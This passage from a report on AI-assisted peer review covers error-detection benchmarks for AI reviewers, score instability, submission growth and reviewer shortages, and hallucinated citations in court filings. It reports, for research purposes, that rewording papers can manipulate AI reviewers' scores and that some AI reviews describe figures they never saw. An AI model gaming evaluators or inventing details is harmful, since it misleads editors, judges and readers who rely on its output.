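| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | Subscription |

The eleven systems together found 93 errors. Running the same model three times didn't uncover any more, but adding a different model did, so the models miss partly different errors. Refine.ink found fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and cost over 150 times as much, yet it found more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did.

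All seven errors that no system found were omissions. One paper had originally stated whether the researchers registered their plan in advance and whether they reported every measure, and this statement was removed. Without it, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but no system did. Litvak cites an earlier test in which models did badly at identifying deleted text even when they had both the original and the shortened document.

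These scores are approximate because another model decided which comments matched which errors, and Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand. Differences of a few errors between systems therefore mean little. Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

### Which errors do they miss?

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. They used four types of error, each at three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. They put four errors in each copy of a paper to keep them sparse.

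The researchers tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical, which runs calculations and has to open the cited papers. The table compares it with GPT-5.5, the best single model, which had nearly 1,000 lines of instructions but no tools.

| Type of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18.2% | 46.7% | 57.8% | 53.3% |
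| Numbers | 79.5% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 73.8% | 91.1% | 77.8% |
| Other | 72.7% | 82.2% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| All errors | 61.3% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 76.7% |

Citation errors, such as reversing what a cited paper concluded, were the hardest to find. GPT-5.5 was much better at finding them in machine learning, probably because it knew more of that literature from training. Opening the cited papers helped mainly in astrophysics. Claude Code, a program from Anthropic that lets a model run code and fetch files, could also have opened papers on arXiv but never did. Human reviewers rarely open cited works either, so an AI reviewer that doesn't open them misses the same kind of error.

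The share of errors found depended heavily on the model and its instructions. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Claude Code's result from 28.8% to 61.0%. It wrote 21 programs to check calculations in the astrophysics papers with these instructions and none without them. An editor who knows only that an AI checked a manuscript therefore has very little idea how thorough the check was.

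The evidence that Skepthical's more elaborate design helps is weaker. Skepthical combines models from three companies, which may explain part of its lead in astrophysics. GPT-5.5 also found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors when given a shorter version of the instructions, a rate statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's 70.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues found a clearer benefit from dividing up the reading. They planted errors in papers in eight fields, including genomics and econometrics, and ran the strongest models on 24 of the papers. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors with a single prompt and 71.6% within OpenAIReview, their program, which divides up the reading. Most of the gain came from errors in the argument, which a reader can often detect only by comparing distant passages. OpenAIReview found 85.2% of the faults in experimental design or analysis but only 47.3% of small changes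 to formulas and numbers. Pooling the results from six models raised the share of errors caught to 83.3%.

Some of the errors the systems missed may not have been errors. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 40 of the planted errors and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors.

At the other extreme, two small models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' test. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older, larger models that anyone can download. The models found 12.1% of 145 planted errors, and 22.2% when instructed to cross-check the paper's claims. Giving them the figures as well as the text made them find fewer errors and award higher scores.

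### Do they find errors that authors really made?

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. A person or model that alters one sentence usually leaves the rest of the paper unchanged, so the altered sentence often contradicts a correct statement elsewhere. But authors who misunderstand their own method are likely to repeat the mistake throughout the paper.

Teo and colleagues tested the same AI reviewer on planted and real errors. They planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers and ranked them by how closely they related to the main claims. At least one of four reviews from their three-pass system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims. In papers withdrawn from arXiv by their authors because of an error, the system found 16.1% of the errors under strict marking and 26.1% when a similar objection was enough.

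The large drop suggests that tests with planted errors overstate performance in practice, but it has other possible causes. The withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, while the planted contradictions were in AI papers. Some authors explained their withdrawal so vaguely that a correct objection might not count as a match. In one case, the authors reported a flaw in Lemma 9 and the AI reviewer questioned the lemma's correctness, but the strict marker rejected the match. The main model was Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025.

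Google's PAT did far better on real errors. Jayaram and colleagues tested it on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, a collection of papers with mistakes that later led to a correction or retraction. The 26 papers contained 29 errors in equations or proofs. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), and PAT, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In a mathematics paper on Banach spaces, the single request accepted a false claim. PAT constructed a counterexample to the claim, which invalidated the paper's main theorem.

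The best result on SPOT was 21.1% when the collection came out in 2025. Models have improved a great deal, but some of the difference comes from the marking. The original marker required exact keywords, while Google's accepted any logically equivalent description, and a researcher checked each decision.

PAT's 89.7% may still be too high an estimate for new manuscripts. The mistakes in SPOT were already public, so the corrections may have been in the model's training data, and PAT can also search the web. For this reason, Teo and colleagues turned off web search in their test on withdrawn papers. PAT also specialises in mathematical errors, so its score could be much lower on faulty experiments or misleading figures.

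Author surveys provide some evidence on new papers. Google offered PAT to people submitting to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, and to ICML, and the tool reviewed more than 4,700 manuscripts before the deadlines. Among authors who answered a survey, 11.6% of the 124 from STOC and 35.4% of the 733 from ICML said PAT had found a significant gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to reply, but many respondents described specific bugs that they then had to repair. One reported rewriting seven or eight pages.

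### How many of the objections are wrong?

An AI reviewer could find every error by objecting to every sentence, so recall means little without precision. Most planted-error tests measure only recall. If a model criticises a sentence that the researchers didn't alter, it may have raised a false alarm or found a real fault in the original paper. Litvak's best system found 71 planted errors but made 512 comments, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were correct.

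Zubeldia and colleagues addressed this by also running each system on the unaltered papers and having other models and programs judge the objections. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections were clearly false, not counting ambiguous cases and objections the reviewer raised only tentatively. Mathematical objections were false much more often: 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, excluding the weakest systems.

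*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol to compare two versions of Claude Opus's objections to 30 papers with the text of those papers. The text supported 87% of the objections from Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and contradicted 8%. For Opus 5.5, released in September, the figures were 83% and 5%. In a larger set of papers, Opus 5.5 typically raised 27 objections per paper and Opus 4.6 raised 12. At those rates, an editor would get about 22 supported objections per paper from Opus 5.5, compared with about ten from Opus 4.6. The Opus 5.5 list would also include one or two objections that the paper contradicts and about three that its text doesn't settle.

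An objection can be correct and still waste the reader's time. When Nguyen and colleagues offered OpenAIReview to the public, users gave its comments 407 likes and 283 dislikes. A model sorted the disliked comments by probable reason and labelled 109 as false alarms, 49 as trivial and 43 as unreasonable demands for detail. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so we can't tell from the votes how common these faults are overall.

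More than 90% of the authors surveyed called PAT's feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML said it was mostly or entirely factual. These authors knew their papers well enough to dismiss a mistaken objection quickly. An editor or a reviewer from a neighbouring field would find that harder, because the objection is itself confident, expert-sounding text. Some AI reviews also contain invented details. When Alharbi gave the two older models a paper's text without its figures, half of their reviews described the figures anyway.

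### Why the scores are less useful than the objections

Some systems also score each paper, and the same model can give a paper different scores on different runs. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review each of 200 ICLR papers ten times. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. But the variation was small. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. Voss treats the inconsistency as a basic failure, but a one-point difference matters mainly for papers near the cutoff for acceptance.

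Replacing a model with a newer version can change far more. Guo had several models score ICLR 2027 submissions with the conference's review form and compared the share each rated above the midpoint, which counts as favouring acceptance. On 183 randomly chosen papers, this share was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6. The share fell by 53 points between two versions of Gemini on 60 papers. Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions didn't remove the gap between the Opus versions. A conference that set a passing score for one version could reject most papers after a routine update, even if the submissions were no worse.

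The two Opus versions agreed much better on which papers were stronger (a correlation of 0.73 in one sample), so their rankings may be useful even when their scores aren't. In samples of 99 to 119 papers, rankings from three recent models matched the average of two human reviewers somewhat better than a third human reviewer's scores did. The samples were small enough that this advantage could be due to chance. Doing better than a third reviewer is also a low standard, because human reviewers agree so little. Across all ICLR 2027 submissions with three reviews, one reviewer's score had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two.

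Authors can also tailor their papers to AI reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that having a model reword a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers without any change to the research. Teo and colleagues also found that AI reviewers remained vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. An AI reviewer whose scores depend on wording has the same weakness as a reader who trusts fluent prose. If a journal used those scores to screen submissions, authors would have a reason to polish the text instead of correcting errors.

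*Stop Automating Peer Review* also found that AI reviewers agree with one another too much, which reduces the range of opinions an editor receives. This is compatible with Litvak's finding that different models catch different errors, because reviewers can agree about a paper's general merits while noticing different faults in it.

### What people notice and AI reviewers don't

People and AI reviewers mostly comment on different parts of a paper. Nguyen and colleagues compared human reviews of 70 machine learning papers with the combined comments of three AI systems. On average, people and AI systems both criticised about seven paragraphs per paper. The AI systems alone criticised another 15, and people alone criticised another nine. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the whole paper, such as its novelty. The AI systems concentrated on experiments, claims and mathematics.

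Comments can be wrong, so this comparison shows where each group looked, not how many errors it found. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a machine learning conference that tested people on a known flaw. Only one of 79 human reviews identified it, while GPT-4, now a very old model, could find certain flaws.

At the AAAI conference, every paper that reached full review received one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score, alongside at least two human ones. Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and reviewers, who rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest lead, 0.67 points, in identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and focused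 more on minor issues. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

The survey measured opinions from people who chose to respond and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors rated the AI reviews more favourably than conference reviewers did. Biswas and colleagues therefore tested the system on 783 planted errors. It found 63.9% of them, while the same model given a single prompt found 42.9%. The results match the complaints about judgment, since the system caught 76.4% of correctness errors but only 44.8% of significance errors.

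Finding an error helps only if someone acts on it. Among the AAAI reviewers and senior committee members who responded, 46.6% said the AI review had raised a concern that a person would have struggled to catch, but only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Some of the concerns may have been minor, or people may have discounted them because they came from a machine.

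### The ICML experiment

ICML 2026 also ran an experiment with its two policies for reviewers, one banning language models and the other allowing limited use. Kim and colleagues worked with the organisers to randomly assign some papers and reviewers to the policies. The permissive policy let reviewers use models to understand the paper, read related work and polish their own text, but not to look for strengths and weaknesses or write the review.

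The policies made almost no difference to the outcome. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers that the organisers randomly moved to the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, but about half of that advantage disappeared once Kim and colleagues accounted for length. When they compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers randomly assigned to each policy, the ratings were practically identical.

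Many reviewers broke the rules, which would have made the two groups more alike. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The policies still changed behaviour. The detector Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written among people randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 35.4% for the permissive group.

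The experiment suggests that limited help with reading and writing neither distorts decisions nor improves them much. It can't show whether AI help leads reviewers to catch more errors, because nobody counted the errors and the permissive policy forbade the use most likely to reveal them. NeurIPS designed a trial for 2026 that may come closer to answering that question. For each paper, it randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, to consult a model with little guidance, or to consult one with more structured guidance. To measure how many errors each group misses, the organisers would also need papers whose errors they already know.

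## Has the volume of submissions outgrown the reviewers?

Submissions to preprint servers, journals and AI conferences have grown quickly since 2024, and experienced reviewers are in short supply. The big AI conferences have found enough people so far by requiring authors to review. Journals mostly rely on volunteers, and at least one has turned a paper away because it lacked the capacity to review it.

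### How fast are submissions growing?

The preprint server arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers also led to almost 9,000 support requests for arXiv's staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), although arXiv had just begun to limit how many papers each author could submit. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%.

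Many of these papers also go to conferences. ICLR received 11,672 submissions for 2025 and 19,809 for 2026, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics*. ICLR's own figure for 2026 is 19,525 because it counts only valid submissions in the right format.

ICLR 2027 seems to be about three times as large, though ICLR's posts about its 2027 submission policies give no total. Hiemstra (2026) put the number at 60,000 in a social media post that includes a screenshot of a table. The screenshot's description gives 55,972 as the count for 2026, which must be wrong because ICLR 2026 received fewer than 20,000. That figure is probably the total for 2013 to 2026, since ICLR 2027 received more submissions than all earlier years combined, according to the screenshot. If so, the 2027 count is more than 55,972, and 60,000 is a reasonable working figure.

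The AAAI conference received nearly 26,000 papers for 2026, its chairs report in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026). *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) gives nearly 29,000, about double the year before. The higher number may include papers that the organisers later removed or the authors withdrew.

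Submissions to journals have grown more slowly. Those to Management Science rose by 22%, from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025, according to *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026). Many journals handle manuscripts through ScholarOne. Josh Dahl, who runs it, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) that its journals received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The previous year's growth was 17%.

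### How much of the growth comes from AI?

From 2016 to 2024, arXiv's September submissions grew by about 9.6% a year. At that rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, so the older trend accounts for only about a fifth of the increase since 2024.

AI tools probably don't explain all the rest, because more people are doing research on AI. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while arXiv as a whole about doubled, according to 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The category may have grown faster because AI researchers are the quickest to use models in their own work, or because the field has attracted many newcomers. The chairs of ICLR 2027 note that much of the growth in machine learning came before AI tools could contribute substantially to research.

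Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fabricated or worthless papers, are another source of growth. They were thriving before ChatGPT, and models have presumably cut their costs too. The counts above don't separate mill papers from the rest, so they don't show how much of the increase comes from mills.

ScholarOne's figures show why the causes are hard to separate. Submissions grew by 81% at journals that received fewer than 15 in a quarter of 2025, and by 20% at those that received more than 1,500. Dahl points out that this could reflect weak AI-assisted papers aimed at journals with little screening, or honest researchers finding new outlets. Part of the difference may also be chance, because choosing journals by their low 2025 numbers picks out many small ones that happened to have a quiet quarter and would probably get more papers in the next one anyway.

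*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of a single journal, covers all 6,957 first submissions to Organization Science from January 2021 to February 2026. The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so authors could already use it for a year of the earlier period, and a comparison with the time before its release might show a larger rise.

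Gartenberg and colleagues used the detector Pangram to give each abstract an AI score, which reflects both how much of the text seems to be AI-written and how sure the detector is. After ChatGPT's release, abstracts with little or no sign of AI became less common, and those with more signs of it accounted for all the growth in submissions. They conclude that AI is the main cause of the rise. But some people who used AI to help write their papers would have submitted one anyway, so the counts alone can't show how many papers exist only because of AI.

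A comparison of business schools gives better evidence. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by how much they published in a list of 24 journals, and some schools then published much more in them. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had similar publication records before 2005 but responded less to the ranking. After ChatGPT's release, submissions to Organization Science rose more from the first group than from the second, both in total and in every category with noticeable AI use. The result was similar when schools in mainland China and Hong Kong were excluded. This suggests that models let authors respond more fully to an existing pressure to publish.

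The extra papers were also harder to read. By January 2026, the average abstract scored 1.28 standard deviations lower on a standard readability formula than in January 2021, though the formula doesn't measure the quality of the research. Abstracts with higher AI scores were harder to follow because they used more jargon and longer words, but they sounded more assured because they hedged less and gave more specific details, such as numbers.

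The editors' decisions say more about that. The table covers submissions made after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise and resubmit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

An invitation to revise is a step short of acceptance. Papers with AI scores of 15% to 30% did at least as well as those with almost no sign of AI, so only heavier use was linked to worse results. Even among equally readable papers, editors were more likely to reject those with high scores. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and editors' decisions was no longer statistically significant. Heavy AI use may therefore be more common among authors whose papers would have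 been weaker anyway.

Most of the extra work fell on the journal's editors. Papers with scores above 30% made up 25% of submissions, 18% of papers sent to reviewers and 11% of invitations to revise. Gartenberg and colleagues, who are editors at the journal, write that human effort has protected the review process so far, "but the humans are getting tired."

### How many reviewers would ICLR 2027 need?

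The number of reviewers a conference needs depends on three quantities:

reviewers needed = papers × reviews per paper ÷ reviews per reviewer

For ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews of 19,525 submissions, or 3.90 reviews per paper and 4.22 per reviewer. If ICLR 2027 has 60,000 submissions and these ratios stay the same, it will need about 55,500 reviewers, three times as many as the year before.

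With no new reviewers, each of the 18,054 reviewers would have to write about 13 reviews. At the median of four hours per review from the survey on the cost of peer review, each would do about 52 hours of unpaid work instead of 17. If they wrote no more reviews than before, each paper would get only 1.3 reviews.

The next table shows how the requirement changes if the organisers ask for more reviews from each person or fewer for each paper.

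| Reviews per paper | Reviews per reviewer | Reviewers needed for 60,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.90 | 4.22 | 55,500 |
| 3.90 | 6 | 39,000 |
| 3 | 6 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 20,000 |

Rejecting more papers before review would also help. ICLR 2026 rejected about 4% of its submissions that way. If ICLR 2027 rejected 20%, the figure in the first row would fall to about 46,000.

ICLR's rules for 2027 make the supply of reviewers grow with the number of papers. They require anyone named on three or more papers to review at least six, with exceptions for people already helping to run the conference. If any author of a paper has had work accepted at a leading conference or journal in the field, at least one of the paper's authors must also register to review at least three papers.

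The second rule would not produce enough reviews by itself. If 80 of 100 papers each had a different reviewer to offer, who wrote the minimum of three reviews, and the other 20 had nobody qualified, there would be 240 reviews, or 2.4 per paper. If 40 papers had nobody qualified, there would be 1.8 per paper. The rest would have to come through the first rule and from any volunteers.

So it matters who writes the additional papers. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author among the conference's reviewers, so they added reviewing work without adding reviewers. The ICLR chairs expected a much higher share for 2027 before they introduced a limit on such papers. If experienced authors write more papers instead, the number of qualified reviewers stays the same and each has to review more. Boboris reports that the number of papers per author is rising sharply at preprint servers.

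### What is lost when a paper gets fewer reviews?

In the planted-error studies, each reviewer found roughly 30% of the serious errors. If reviewers notice errors independently, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers finds a particular error is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. That chance is 76% with four reviewers and 51% with two.

Overworked reviewers may also notice less, so the middle column of the table assumes that each finds only 20% of errors. In the last column the average is 30% again, but half the errors are fairly easy and each reviewer finds 60% of them, while no reviewer can find the other half.

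| Reviews per paper | Each finds 30% | Each finds 20% | Half easy, half invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 36% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 49% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 59% | 49% |

The last column shows why it is optimistic to assume that reviewers catch errors independently. When reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the third and fourth often catch only what the first two did. Going from four reviewers to two therefore loses only seven percentage points in that column, compared with 25 under the simple formula. Finding errors that all of them miss takes a different kind of reviewer, such as a statistician, or a check of the data.

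Bhargava and colleagues warn that reviewers who privately consult similar models will tend to make the same errors, and that an editor who doesn't know they used models will take their agreement as independent support. This is a realistic concern, since Kim and colleagues found that many ICML reviewers used a model despite a ban.

More papers with fewer reviews each could let through many more errors. If one submission in five has a serious error and each reviewer has an independent 30% chance of finding it, reviewers would miss the error in about 940 of 19,525 papers with four reviews each, and in about 5,900 of 60,000 papers with two reviews each. Far fewer of these flawed papers would be published, because conferences reject most papers for other reasons.

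### Why delays can grow suddenly

Editors also need reviewers to judge a paper's overall quality. Bhargava and colleagues built a mathematical model of a journal in which each reviewer gives an imperfect estimate of that quality and the editor averages the estimates. The error in the average, measured as a variance, is:

error = 1 ÷ (number of reviewers × their skill × the effect of the time they spend)

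Halving the number of reviewers doubles this error. Each extra hour of reviewing helps, but less than the one before. An editor who wants a given level of accuracy therefore needs a certain amount of reviewers' time per paper, and the total time available limits how many papers the journal can handle.

The model then treats the journal as a queue, where the average time to a decision is:

waiting time = 1 ÷ (papers the journal can handle per month − papers that arrive per month)

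If a journal can handle 100 papers a month and submissions rise from 80 to 90 a month, the wait doubles. At 95 the wait is four times as long as it was at 80, and at 99 it is 20 times as long. A journal that has coped well for years can therefore develop long delays after a fairly small rise in submissions, which Bhargava and colleagues call a "capacity cliff".

The model holds the total supply of reviewers' time fixed, but real journals can recruit more reviewers, ask for shorter reviews or turn away more papers at the start. The equation is therefore more useful as a warning that delays may come with little notice than as a forecast for any particular journal.

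In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, Stephen Turner (2026) describes submitting a survey of software practices in bioinformatics with several colleagues. The journal rejected it without review. It wrote that submissions had increased dramatically over the past few months and that "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace."

The letter contained no criticism of the paper. Turner doesn't name the journal, and editors sometimes give a polite reason for rejecting a paper they don't want, so this one case can't show how common such rejections are. But Turner also describes the shortage from a reviewer's side. He had reviewed 13 manuscripts for one journal in six months and was turning down more requests than ever.

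### How overload can feed itself

Poor reviewing can attract more submissions. The statistician Kevin Gross and the biologist Carl Bergstrom described this feedback loop in a mathematical model published in PLOS Biology in February 2026. In their model, a rise in submissions exhausts the supply of suitable reviewers. Journals then ask less qualified people, or ask the same people to review more, so reviews become less accurate. Authors notice that weak papers have a better chance at journals once out of reach, and they submit more of them.

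The last step depends on authors knowing something about the quality of their own work. When review is accurate, authors with weak papers have little reason to try a leading journal, so many of those papers are never submitted. Suppose an author thinks publication in such a journal is worth ten times the effort of submitting. The author should then submit if the chance of acceptance is above 10%. If careful reviewers would accept the paper 5% of the time and hurried ones 15%, the author submits only when reviewers are hurried.

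Language models can start the same loop by reducing the effort a paper takes. If they halve that effort, the author needs only a 5% chance of acceptance, so some papers that weren't worth submitting before become worth submitting.

Most journals don't pay reviewers, so they can't attract more of them by raising wages, as an ordinary business short of workers could. Gross and Bergstrom identify this as one reason the loop is hard to stop.

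Their model shows how such a loop could work but doesn't establish that one is under way, though there are signs that part of it is real. The ICLR chairs mention junior researchers with a backlog of good papers, which they are resubmitting because of poor reviews in earlier rounds. ICLR 2026 rejected 8,408 papers, and authors withdrew another 5,042. Many of these will have gone to other conferences, which count them as new submissions and have to find reviewers for them again. Some of the growth in submissions therefore comes from researchers resubmitting the same papers more often.

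### Does refuting always cost more than asserting?

In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini quipped that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. People now call this Brandolini's law, although it wasn't based on any measurement.

Reviewing a paper used to take less work than writing it. If a paper takes 200 hours to research and write, four reviews of four hours each add only 8% to that time. If a model reduces the author's time to ten hours, the same reviews take 60% longer than the paper did.

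The experiments on AI research give mixed evidence on whether review can keep pace. Specialists needed days to grade the two papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, but the AI judge in Lee and colleagues' test needed only minutes per paper, because it had the code, the logs and a list of conditions. How much work it takes to refute a claim depends largely on what the author has to provide with it.

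Editors also don't have to refute a paper to reject it. They can require the author to make a convincing case and stop reading if the paper doesn't make one, which may take a few minutes. They are doing this more often. Between 2022 and 2025, rejections before review at ScholarOne's journals rose by 72% while decisions of all kinds rose by 43%, according to Dahl. There were 1.69 such rejections for every accepted paper in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025.

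Editors can reject a weak paper quickly partly because they rely on first impressions. As models get better at writing papers that make a good first impression, more weak papers will need a full review, and editors who become stricter to save time will reject more good ones. Brandolini's remark fits public arguments better than peer review, because a false claim that has already spread can do harm until somebody answers it.

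### Are there enough reviewers after all?

Reviewer pools at the largest AI conferences have also grown. AAAI's committee tripled in a year to about 28,000 people, according to Verma, while submissions doubled, so there were more committee members per paper than the year before.

| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI 2026 | nearly 26,000 | about 28,000, including senior committee members | 0.9 |
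| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 1.1 |
| ICML 2026 | over 24,000 | about 17,000 | 1.4 |

AAAI achieved this by expecting every author to join the reviewer pool unless exceptional circumstances prevented it, then vetting them by research experience. Most papers have several authors (AAAI 2026 had about 70,000), so a conference that can call on a good share of them has plenty of potential reviewers. The chairs, Jenkins and Taylor, report that every paper received at least two human reviews, and those promoted to the second phase received at least three. Two first-phase reviews per paper works out to fewer than two reviews per committee member.

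Some of the additional papers are also good. The ICLR 2026 papers with no author among the reviewers were accepted about half as often as the others, even among those that reached full review. But the ICLR chairs call many of them excellent, and the acceptance rates imply that the conference accepted roughly 500 of them. ICLR accepted 3,703 papers in 2025 and 5,355 in 2026. Conferences tend to accept a fairly steady share of submissions, so the increase doesn't prove that 1,652 more papers met the same standard. Still, it would be surprising if a 70% rise in submissions had brought no good research.

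Outside these conferences, researchers may be growing less willing to review. A commenter on Dahl's post, citing an earlier industry report, says researchers' availability for peer review fell by almost a third between 2018 and 2024. Journals usually can't require authors to review in exchange for considering their papers, and the smallest journals often have only part-time editors and volunteers to find reviewers.

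Even at the conferences, a large pool of reviewers may lack expertise. The ICLR chairs warn that people at the very start of their careers may not recognise common mistakes in experimental design or be able to judge whether a finding is new. If reviewers find errors independently of one another, it would take six or seven who each find 20% of the errors to match four who each find 30%. A conference that replaces experienced reviewers with beginners would therefore need more reviews per paper to catch as many errors, just when it has the most papers to review.

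## How do courts, software projects, encyclopedias and newsrooms cope?

Courts, software projects, Wikipedia and newsrooms each rely on different people to check for errors, and those people have different reasons to do it well. A lawyer who finds an error in an opponent's brief may win the case, while a peer reviewer gains little by finding one in a manuscript.

### Courts

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and opposing lawyers are paid to answer those arguments. An invented case is therefore likely to reach someone with a reason to look it up.

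On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. Nine days later the firm wrote to the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations and other errors, and listed a correction for each (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). There were about three dozen errors, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Some were made-up passages attributed to real cases, and others were clerical slips that the firm did not attribute to AI. The firm had policies and training in place, but it was the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, that flagged the errors, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*.

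Large firms seldom appear in cases about AI errors in court filings. In Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, an analysis of 114 US cases up to October 2025, 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small practices also make up much of the profession, so this figure doesn't establish that their lawyers make more errors.

The best-known count comes from a database that the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. The total rose from about 712 in December 2025 (*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Bloomberg Government, 2025) to 2,334 in late November 2026 (*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*,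 Robert, 2026).

The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first 54 days of the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and thinks hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts. He has developed software that checks legal references, so this view runs against his commercial interest.

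The latest figures will probably rise, because Charlotin is still adding older decisions. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of the additions date from before October. Courts also take time to rule on a faulty filing. The drop from the first quarter to the third is better evidence of a decline than the low number since then.

Better models may not fully explain the decline. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft the same 92 legal documents. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. But GPT-5.1 is now a year old, so the experiment can't rule out that later models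 caused the decline.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* puts documented incidents at only about one per 41,000 US cases filed since January 2023. But many lawsuits end before anyone writes a detailed legal argument, and the count leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that a lawyer corrected before a judge commented on them.

### When the opponent doesn't look

Opposing lawyers don't always check each other's citations, even though they have an incentive to. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes a California dispute between former partners over custody of a dog. The woman's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The man's lawyer replied without noticing, then drafted a court order that cited them as real, and the trial judge adopted it. The man appealed because the judge had relied on fake cases. The appeals court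 agreed that this was an error but refused to help him because his own lawyer had put the cases in the order.

Other courts have begun to penalise or criticise lawyers for failing to check their opponents' citations. In another California case, the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations, but also refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had failed to spot them. A Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations. These decisions give lawyers more reason to check, though they also burden one side with work that the other created.

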